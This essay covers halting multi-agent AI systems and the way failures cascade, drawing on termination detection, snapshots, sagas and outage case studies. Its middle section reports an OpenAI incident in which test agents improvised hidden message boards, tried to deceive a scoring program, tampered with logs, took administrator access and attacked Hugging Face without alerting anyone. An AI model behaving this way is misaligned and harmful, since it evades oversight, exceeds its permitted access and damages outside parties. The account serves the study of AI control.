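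Even if the employee does everything in the table and also cancels the nightly job, the 12 refunds at the payment company will still go through. Only that company can stop them, if its rules allow it.

### Knowing that the work has ended

Suppose the employee ended all three agents and now wants to check that nothing is still happening. At 14:20 no agent is running and the queue has delivered everything that was ready, but one refund is scheduled for a retry at 14:30. That refund is easy to find if the employee knows where to look, but a message in transit is harder to find. Zhu and Wang describe a sender that reports an empty outbox just before sending a message, and a receiver that reports an empty inbox just before accepting it. Someone reading these two accurate reports could wrongly conclude that no work remains.

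Computer scientists have known how to solve this problem, under certain conditions, for more than forty years. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) considered work that begins at one machine and spreads as machines pass tasks to one another. In their method, every message must eventually receive a signal in return. Each machine keeps two counts. C is the number of messages it has received but not yet answered, and D is the number it has sent without getting a signal back. A machine may send a signal only if

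C > 1, or C = 1 and D = 0

A machine can answer most messages at any time, but it must hold back its last answer until it has no more messages to send and every message it has sent has been answered. The last answer always goes to the machine that first brought it into the work.

In the shop, the orchestrator sends a case to the payments agent, which sends an order to the queue. The payments agent may finish its part at once, but its C and D are both 1, so it cannot signal the orchestrator yet. Once the payment service signals the queue, the queue can signal the payments agent, whose D falls to 0. The agent then signals the orchestrator. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that D at the starting machine returns to zero only after the work ends, and within a bounded number of steps. This is because the links through which machines first joined the work always form a tree that connects the starting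 machine to every machine still busy.

The proof holds for any network layout, even one with loops. But it assumes that the work starts in one place, that a machine at rest never starts sending messages by itself, that each machine sends only finitely many messages, and that every message gets its signal. The nightly job breaks the second assumption by starting itself at 02:00. An agent that keeps finding new tasks for itself may break the third. An agent that leaves a note in shared memory has in effect sent a message that nobody counts, and another company's service may never send the required signals. Creating new subagents is less of an obstacle. *Distributed termination detection for dynamic systems* (Dhamdhere, Iyer and Reddy) presents a method that allows processes to appear and disappear during the work.

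Killing an agent also disrupts the count. The agent never sends the signal it was due to send, so the starting machine waits forever, which is safer than wrongly reporting that the work has ended. If the killed agent is the orchestrator, where the work started, nothing is left to receive the final signal.

Another approach is to record the state of the whole system and look for unfinished work. However, nobody can inspect every component at the same moment. Suppose a refund order is moving from the queue to the payment service. If staff inspect the queue before the order leaves and the payment service after it arrives, they will count it twice. If they inspect the payment service before the order arrives and the queue after it has left, they will miss it.

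*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) solves this with markers, special messages that separate what was sent before a recording from what was sent after it. A component that records its state sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. When a component receives its first marker, it records its own state, if it hasn't already, and records the channel that brought the marker as empty if it had not recorded its state before. On each other incoming channel, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker, which are the messages that were in transit. Together, the recordings count each order exactly once.

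The snapshot may combine states that never existed at the same moment. It is still useful for checking a stable property, which is one that remains true once it becomes true. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through the recorded state on its way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. If the snapshot shows that all work has ended, then all work had ended by the time the recording finished. If it shows unfinished work, there was unfinished work when the recording began, but that work may have ended since.

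The proof requires a fixed set of components and channels, and every channel must deliver all messages without error, in order and within a finite time. Markers must also travel along every channel, including those that run through other companies. Stability is the hardest condition for AI agents to meet, because "no agent is working" is not a stable property if a timer or a stored plan can restart the work. Engineers can partly fix this by counting a scheduled job as unfinished work, so that a snapshot at 23:00 would show the job due at 02:00. It is much harder to do the same for a sentence in shared memory that a future agent might act on.

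Zhu and Wang propose a different test: whether withdrawn authority can still produce a new effect. This matters more to them than whether every process is idle, because an agent may legitimately keep running for another department, and a system with no running agents may still have a valid credential and a timer. In their method, a central record retires the old authority, and then every service that can carry out an effect blocks it. The services also account for each message they exchanged and anything they accepted before the block.

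A test of this idea used a small program that scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the effect. With cancellation alone, the effect went through in both runs. It also went through when the central record retired the authority but the receiving service had no block. With the block in place, the service rejected it in both runs. The effects were simulated on one machine, so the test confirms the logic but doesn't show how often such late effects occur in practice.

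The method has three possible verdicts: the old authority can produce no new effects, it still can, or nobody can tell. If a service offers no way to check or block its pending work, the verdict is always that nobody can tell, however long staff wait. The shop may often get this verdict because its payment company reveals little about its internal workings.

### Undoing what has already happened

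Once an effect has occurred, the only remaining option is to reverse it or make up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to do this for long database tasks. A saga is a task divided into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Every step that might need reversing has a compensating step, written C₁, C₂ and so on. The system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or, if it has to give up after step j, run

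T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation need not restore the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline booking example, the compensating step subtracts one from the number of reserved seats. It must not restore the old number, since other customers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime. Some actions can only be roughly remedied, for example by sending a second letter to explain that the first was a mistake. Others, such as a missile launch, may have no remedy.

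The guarantee depends on a programmer having written a compensating step for each action in advance. But an agent chooses its actions as it goes, and tianpan.co's *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026) argues that agents behave like sagas whose compensating steps nobody wrote. Garcia-Molina and Salem also acknowledge that an error in a compensating step leaves the system stuck, and they recommend that a programmer step in. When a saga runs processes in parallel, the software has to track every process it starts so that it can end them all before compensating. It can't do this if an agent starts work through a route nobody records.

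Other components may meanwhile have acted on the result. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain that if a second transaction has read data written by a first, undoing the first is not enough, because the second may also be wrong. Undoing the second may then affect a third. For example, if the shop's stock system has ordered a new kettle because of the fraudulent refund, getting the £60 back will not cancel the order.

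### Stopping everything at once

One might object that the employee needs this bookkeeping only because they stop one component at a time. If the shop switched off all its computers at 14:00, no agent could write an order, the queue could not deliver one, and the nightly job could not run.

This would keep 48 of the 60 refunds from going out for as long as the computers stayed off. It is also the right response when an agent is doing damage every second, as the Meta director's was. Lu recommends that in such an emergency staff shut the system down first and check afterwards what is still running.

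But the 40 orders would still be on the queue's disk. When the computers came back on, the queue would resume deliveries, including the overdue retry. Restarting can also repeat finished work. Khan reports a LangGraph fault in which a crash while saving progress led one machine to repeat a completed step, including its effects on outside systems, while another machine with an identical crash did not. Lu therefore advises reviewing any saved state before a restart.

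Stopping "everything" also covers only what the shop can reach. Switching off its computers would not end a subagent on another company's server, and might trigger a backup task there that was set to start when a signal from the shop stopped. It would not reverse the 12 refunds or recall any emails that had already told customers to expect their money. Gulf News reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models, as well as stop an agent's own processes.

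A sudden shutdown can also leave the shop with incomplete records. If the queue was sending an order at exactly 14:00, the payment company may have accepted it without the shop receiving the confirmation, so the shop cannot tell from its own records whether 12 or 13 refunds are on their way. Sending the order again may pay the customer twice, while deleting it may leave an honest customer unpaid. Staff have to check with the payment company before they switch the queue back on.

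## Unplanned connections and the OpenAI agents of July 2026

To stop every component that can produce an effect, someone has to know which components those are and how they are connected. Operators usually get this information from the design, which covers the agents they started and the links they built. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which it intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

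### Designed and actual communication graphs

A communication graph has a point for each component and an arrow wherever one component can pass information to another. The designed graph contains the arrows that the builders intended. The actual graph contains an arrow from A to B whenever there is some place where A can write and B can read, whatever that place is for. If W(p) is the set of components that can write to a place p, and R(p) is the set that can read it, the arrows are all the pairs in

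W(p₁) × R(p₁) ∪ W(p₂) × R(p₂) ∪ …

with one term for each shared place. A place can be a folder, a cache, a log, a customer database or a public website.

A single overlooked shared location can create many connections between agents. If 1,200 agents can all read and write one folder, 719,400 pairs of agents can exchange messages. Files also remain after the agents that wrote them have stopped, so later agents can still read them. Closing one location does not disconnect agents that also share another.

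The shop's refund system has an unplanned connection of this kind. Its research agent adds notes to the case file, and the payments agent reads the file before it writes a refund order. A note that the customer "is also owed £40" is in effect a message to the payments agent, even though the research agent has no authority over it and the designers built no link between them.

### From a missing file to a rebuilt service

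OpenAI runs its test agents in containers, which are isolated software environments. Agents often need to install software, so the company gave them access to an internal package store, its own copy of a product called Artifactory. In the designed graph, the store only supplied software, but agents could also write to it and read what other agents had written.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They used a shared credential that OpenAI had issued, so they did not have to break into anything. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from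 the notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into test software through a specified weakness. They also recognised that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and they kept using those rights until their activity crashed the store late on 4 July.

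On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July it was running a rebuilt version that had no shared credential and allowed fewer kinds of request. The change also erased the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or what it meant. The company had repaired the service but had not looked for other places where its agents could write to one another.

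### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of the next six days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the records of their reasoning and actions.

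OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. On 8 July some of them found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt store, using only the permissions they needed to install software. Late that evening another agent, unaware of those notes, opened a second message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The second board became the main one, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

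Most of the agents that went looking for help had tasks they could not do. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to get the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained that way, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers they had.

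The attack grew out of that effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects and joined in, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. By OpenAI's count, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one such program to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

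Accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to cheat the test and had inferred that the company might host its solutions. METR believes that they mainly wanted clues about the scoring program. It used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model found interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89, so the two explanations are largely compatible.

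At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but does not know which. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the rest. By then, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Neither company yet knew whose agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events, but does not identify the model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure led its staff to the ExploitGym agents, and about five and a half hours after the alert, staff began to stop the runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials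 among files the agents had stored with another company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two investigations connected when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had.

### How the work passed from agent to agent

The agent that opened the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted its findings and unfinished projects as an encoded file. The new agent read the file and skipped work already done, such as inspecting some source code. No person had arranged the handover, and the system's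 design included no connection between the two agents.

The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. METR examined the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The figure covers only agents that used the board, and it counts those that received such work whether or not they carried it out.

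It is still good evidence of long delegation chains in a system where OpenAI had given no agent authority over another. In He's study of coding sessions, no subagent was found to have started another, but the study measured delegation by counting the agents that other agents launched. That count would have missed the chains on the board, because the successor recruited agents that were already running.

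Stopping the successor would probably not have prevented the attack. Of the 30 sampled agents, 21 had received no work that traced back to it. Its share of assignments had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, and other agents coordinated most of the attack. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 25 did so even partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. Many others seem to have read the news on the board and joined unasked, so the board was a better target for intervention than any single agent.

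The agents also used stop commands of their own, marking messages HOLD, VETO or STOP to keep out of one another's way, with mixed success. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages.

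No one at OpenAI took part in any of this, and no agent told anyone there about it. METR searched all its records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some work continued after an agent's run ended, because several agents had left behind small programs to report to the board. When a fault reset an agent's container, the agent's memory reverted to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

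### Which premises failed

The premise about the inventory requires the person in charge to know what the system consists of. It failed even though people at OpenAI had the information. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June, but the information did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents.

OpenAI could not have listed other parts of the system in advance. The agents worked through a sandbox that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in a stranger's account at another service. OpenAI had trouble listing the parts even during the clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version of the model.

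The knowledge and authority needed to stop the agents were split among several companies. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know that they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems, and it had to contact Modal to get them out of the sandbox.

OpenAI also stopped the runs too late. It began to end them 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for.

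The rebuilt package store shows how work can resume after a stop. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, the old messages and the flaws it knew of, yet agents were leaving notes again about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI points out that the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded the use of improvised channels. If this made the agents more likely to try again, part of the cause was in the model itself, and repairing the store could not remove it. In the records that METR read, an agent works out the idea step by step from what it noticed in the store, which is consistent with a learned habit but doesn't prove one.

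On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and program code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents that left them may well have stopped days before.

The incident provides little evidence about the two remaining premises, which concern agents' willingness to stop and what would be lost by stopping them. Neither report describes anyone asking the agents to stop. The on-call staff on 27 June judged a stop unnecessary, and there is no sign that they thought too much would be lost by it. There is also no sign that the off switch would have failed if someone had used it that day.

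Tampering with records made it harder to establish afterwards what had happened. METR found that agents had planted false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records (roughly 7%). All of these entries were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to rewrite existing entries, but METR found no successful attempt before 14 July. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's 96 cases, unless OpenAI means different logs.

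### Evidence that intervention worked

Activity on the board fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that stopping individual agents has some effect. METR attributes part of the drop to the attack's lack of useful results. Some activity continued, as the remaining agents took control of the package store again on 13 July, and a later group rediscovered the board and adopted its system of signatures.

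Hugging Face's intervention was more decisive, at least for its own systems. Revoking credentials worked much like cancelling the shop's payment key, and Hugging Face could do it without knowing how many agents there were, who ran them or how they communicated. Some agents noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait. One posted on the board that a credential no longer worked.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the models were tested under reduced safeguards. They ran without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the instructions that OpenAI gives its products, or a second model to review risky actions. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with its cybersecurity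 filters off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions of its coding product can cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level.

That is a large reduction, but its value depends on how many agents are running. One per cent of 700 attackers is still seven, although seven agents would have had far less help from one another. The first notes came from training tasks in which an agent lacked a file, a common situation in office work, and not from a hacking test. METR adds that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

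Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. According to OpenAI, agents were more likely to use it when their tasks were harder and when they could spend longer reasoning. Companies that give agents long, hard jobs should therefore expect more of this behaviour than they see in short tests.

### The limits of METR's investigation

METR investigated the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records it read date from 7 July or later. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the message boards of May, the events of 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response, so the account of those matters comes from OpenAI alone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that it mentioned every important redaction.

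The data are nearly complete for the main board. METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each one. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author. OpenAI's first list of the agents involved came from about 285 records it had collected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those records covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, even though the company had full access and weeks of hindsight.

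OpenAI selected most of the larger collection by searching for agents that had used the main board, so the collection could be missing agents that communicated only through other channels. METR and OpenAI both found such channels, but METR believes they carried a small minority of the messages.

A more serious weakness is that people read only a fraction of the material. Many records run to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that took the researchers some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had misled its researchers. The figure of 700 attackers comes from this automated classification and is best read as an estimate. The evidence for the board's existence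 and the size of its traffic is much stronger because it comes directly from the stored messages.

### Hidden connections in public test software

OpenAI's package store was not the only oversight of its kind. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent looked for similar connections in 14 deployments of publicly available agent tests, covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and mobile phone use. They read the default settings and launch instructions, and tried out selected connections on their own machines.

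Their clearest comparison is between shared and separate networks. Under the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent, two containers for unrelated tasks joined the same network. The researchers passed three newly generated codes from one container to the other, using only the agent's ordinary way of running commands. When they disconnected the receiving container from the network, the transfer failed, but the container could still do its own work. Another system, Harbor, gives each session a separate network, and there the sender could read its own code but the other container could not.

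Both systems put each agent in its own container, so a diagram of only agents and containers would look the same for both. The systems differ in a network setting that an operator might never check.

The other deployments varied just as much. One browsing test gives separate sessions the same user accounts on the same web applications, so one agent could in principle leave text for another. One attempt at a programming test could overwrite another's results in the scoring software. A test that simulates a shop creates fresh data for every run, which prevents agents from leaving text for each other in that way.

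The audit shows that information can cross between containers, but it did not test whether agents would send it, since the researchers told the receiving container where to look and no AI model took part in the transfer. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish the paths that exist from the contacts that agents make. They use an epidemic model and 20 test scenarios to study separately what happens when an agent receives another's unsafe plan. The audit covered only 14 selected deployments, so it also does not show how common such paths are. An operator can run the same check with little effort by writing a random code in one container and trying to read it from another.

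Such a check covers only the operator's own systems. Wu and colleagues also describe an episode on DSEWiki, a public wiki whose reconstructed page histories contained about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. The count relies on how the agents described themselves, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. If an agent can write to the open internet, its actual communication graph includes every page that it can edit and another agent can read. An operator cannot list all of those pages but can restrict where the agent can write.

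## How failures cascade through dependencies

When components depend on one another, someone who knows every component of a system may still fail to stop the right one in time, and stopping it may not improve matters. If staff switch off the payments agent in the shop's refund system, the effect on the other components is much the same as if it had crashed. A deliberate stop can therefore start a cascading failure, in which the fault or overload of one component causes others to fail in turn.

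### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling are bound to have serious accidents, however careful their operators. Interactive complexity means components can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means one step follows another fast and with little slack, so a problem spreads before anyone can contain it.

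Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives an example of interactive complexity. Poor memory settings on a front-end server use up its processor time, which slows its requests. More requests are then in progress, and they take memory away from the cache, which stores ready answers. With fewer ready answers, the front end sends more requests to a back-end server, which collapses. Engineers looking at the collapsed server are unlikely to trace the whole chain during the outage, especially if another team owns the front end.

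Perrow thought that complexity calls for people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling calls for immediate, centrally prescribed responses. An organisation that has both problems cannot easily centralise and decentralise authority at the same time.

Critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, object that Perrow offered no way to measure complexity or coupling. He placed industries on a chart by his own judgement, and an analyst who already knows that a plant had an accident may rate it high on both because of that knowledge. This makes the theory hard to refute. Engineers examining a single system have less of a problem, because they can measure spare capacity and the time between steps. In the shop, for example, staff have six minutes between an order entering the queue and its delivery. Complexity is harder to measure, because a count of known connections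 omits the ones nobody planned, such as the message board in OpenAI's package store.

### Lost inputs, shifted load and retries

The simplest cascade starts when a component loses an input it needs. How far the failure spreads depends largely on how long other components wait for an answer. Google describes a service with 1,000 workers that receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so only about 100 workers are busy. Then part of a database fails, and 5% of requests never get an answer. If workers wait up to 100 seconds before giving up, those 50 requests a second will occupy 5,000 workers, five times as many as the service has. About 80% of all requests then fail, although the database could still answer 95% of them. If the database had returned an error immediately, only 5% would have failed. Operators who stop a component should therefore make it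 refuse requests instead of leaving them unanswered.

A second kind of cascade occurs when a stopped component's work moves to others. Suppose ten identical agents each work at 95% of capacity. If staff stop one and a dispatcher shares its work equally among the other nine, each would have to work at about 106% of capacity. Overloaded software often completes less work than before because it runs out of memory or crashes. In Google's example, a group of servers that could handle 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after another group fails, and the number it handles successfully drops well below 1,000.

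Recovering from such a state requires cutting the load by much more than the last increase. If a service works at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000, cutting the load to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because most of its servers are down by then. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

Retries multiply work instead of moving it. Imagine a database that has stopped answering, with three layers of software above it: a back end, a front end and a program in the customer's browser. Each makes up to four attempts. The back end tries the database four times and reports a failure. The front end counts that as one failed attempt and asks again, until the database has received 4 × 4 = 16 requests. The browser does the same with the front end, so one click by one customer can produce

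4 × 4 × 4 = 4³ = 64

requests to the database. A fourth layer would make it 256.

The figure of 64 is a maximum, which applies when every attempt fails. If each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is

(1 − q⁶⁴) / (1 − q)

This multiplier is 2 when half the attempts fail and about 10 when 90% fail, so retries add little load while the database mostly works and far more when it is least able to handle them. Deliberately stopping the database produces the largest multiplier, because every attempt fails. If staff switch it off for ten minutes, it may face a flood of repeated requests when they switch it on again. Google recommends not retrying at several layers, waiting longer and at random intervals between attempts, capping the number of retries per minute, and using a distinct signal for permanent errors.

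### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes overloads that persist after their trigger is gone. In its account, a system in a stable state has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload. A system in a vulnerable state still works normally, but a temporary overload can push it into a metastable failure, in which its own reactions keep it overloaded and it gets very little useful work done.

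Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can process 35 requests in each time step. Customers send 30 per step, and a program repeats any unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers after a short surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when customers are again sending only 30.

The tipping point is a queue of 140 requests, which takes the server four steps to process. Beyond that, a new request waits so long that the program sends a second copy before the server answers the first. The 30 new requests per step then become at least 60 arrivals, but the server can still process only 35. Without retries, its spare capacity of five requests per step would have cleared a queue of 140 in 28 steps.

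Each part of this system behaves sensibly by itself. The program repeats a request in case it got lost, and the server answers whatever arrives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such faults "sins of composition", because components that each restore stability on their own can destabilise one another. Having the server answer original requests before repeated ones may eliminate the failure without any extra capacity.

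Metastable failures don't always look like overload. In one that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe, the number of active servers on a large gaming platform kept rising and falling.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. They include at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over about ten years. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and one failure lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by dropping requests. That figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers treated load reduction as one of the signs of a metastable failure. They also relied on their own judgement where reports were vague.

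Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second, or 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. An operator may have run the service this way for years without trouble, but that record is little evidence of what would happen if someone stopped the cache.

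Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues on metastable failures but thought it overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. These failures can be predicted to some extent. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) used queueing models and simulations to predict when a simple example service would become vulnerable.

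### Networks that depend on each other

Failures can also pass back and forth between two networks that depend on each other. A power station may depend on a computer to control it, while the computer depends on the station for electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two networks that have equal numbers of nodes. Each node has one partner in the other network, and it keeps working only if its partner works and it stays connected to the main cluster of its own network.

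Suppose some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail with them. Other nodes in A lose contact with its main cluster and also fail, along with their partners in B. These losses break B into pieces, and the nodes cut off from B's main cluster fail along with their partners in A. The process continues until the remaining nodes form one cluster in both networks, or until almost none remain.

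Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the first failure, and k the average number of links per node. For networks with random links, a main cluster survives only if

p > 1/k for a single network
p > 2.4554/k for two interdependent networks with the same k

With four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but a pair of interdependent networks collapses after losing about 39%.

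The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that an interdependent system can also fail all at once, whereas a single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. In the example with four links, about 31% of all nodes still work just before the threshold, roughly half of those that survived the first failure, but if a few more fail at the start, practically none work.

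Hubs, which are nodes with many links, usually protect a single network against random failures. They offer less protection in a pair of interdependent networks, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

These thresholds apply to very large random networks in which every node has exactly one partner, with no backup and no repair, so a company could not use them to calculate how many agents it can safely switch off. But the model shows why testing each network separately can make the combined system seem safer than it is, and why a system that has kept working after several shutdowns may fail after one more.

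### Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made a fault worse while trying to fix it. The fault was in the firm's order router, the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and it cost Knight more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the official account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

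Knight's router ran on eight servers. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, without retesting the function. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer received that signal. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

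While the router kept trading, staff at Knight looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and only the new code had kept it inactive, so incoming orders now activated it there too. The attempt was reasonable, since Google advises engineers facing a cascading failure to check for recent changes and consider reversing them.

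It would have been better to disconnect the router from the market, which would have stopped new trades without anyone having to know which server was at fault. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An account that collected the unexpected trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders.

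Knight also had time to act before the effects began. From about 08:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 09:30. Once trading began, even fully disconnecting the system would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

During an outage at AWS, engineers repaired the original fault within three hours, but the last services did not recover until much later. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS ran three independent copies of this program for safety. One copy was running very late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which had just installed the new set,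 then deleted the old one as out of date. This left DynamoDB in Northern Virginia with no address, and the automation could not repair the error.

The fault occurred at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored the addresses by 02:25. Yet EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, did not fully recover until 13:50, more than eleven hours later. Existing virtual computers kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

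EC2's management program must check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and it cannot start new instances on a server without a lease. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after its trigger had gone. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 04:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 05:28 the program had leases on all its servers.

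That recovery left a network management system with a large backlog, so new virtual computers started without proper connections. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, then marked healthy machines as faulty, removed them from service and put them back after the next check. The extra activity overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors at 09:36 by switching off the failover, a safety mechanism that was by then causing much of the damage.

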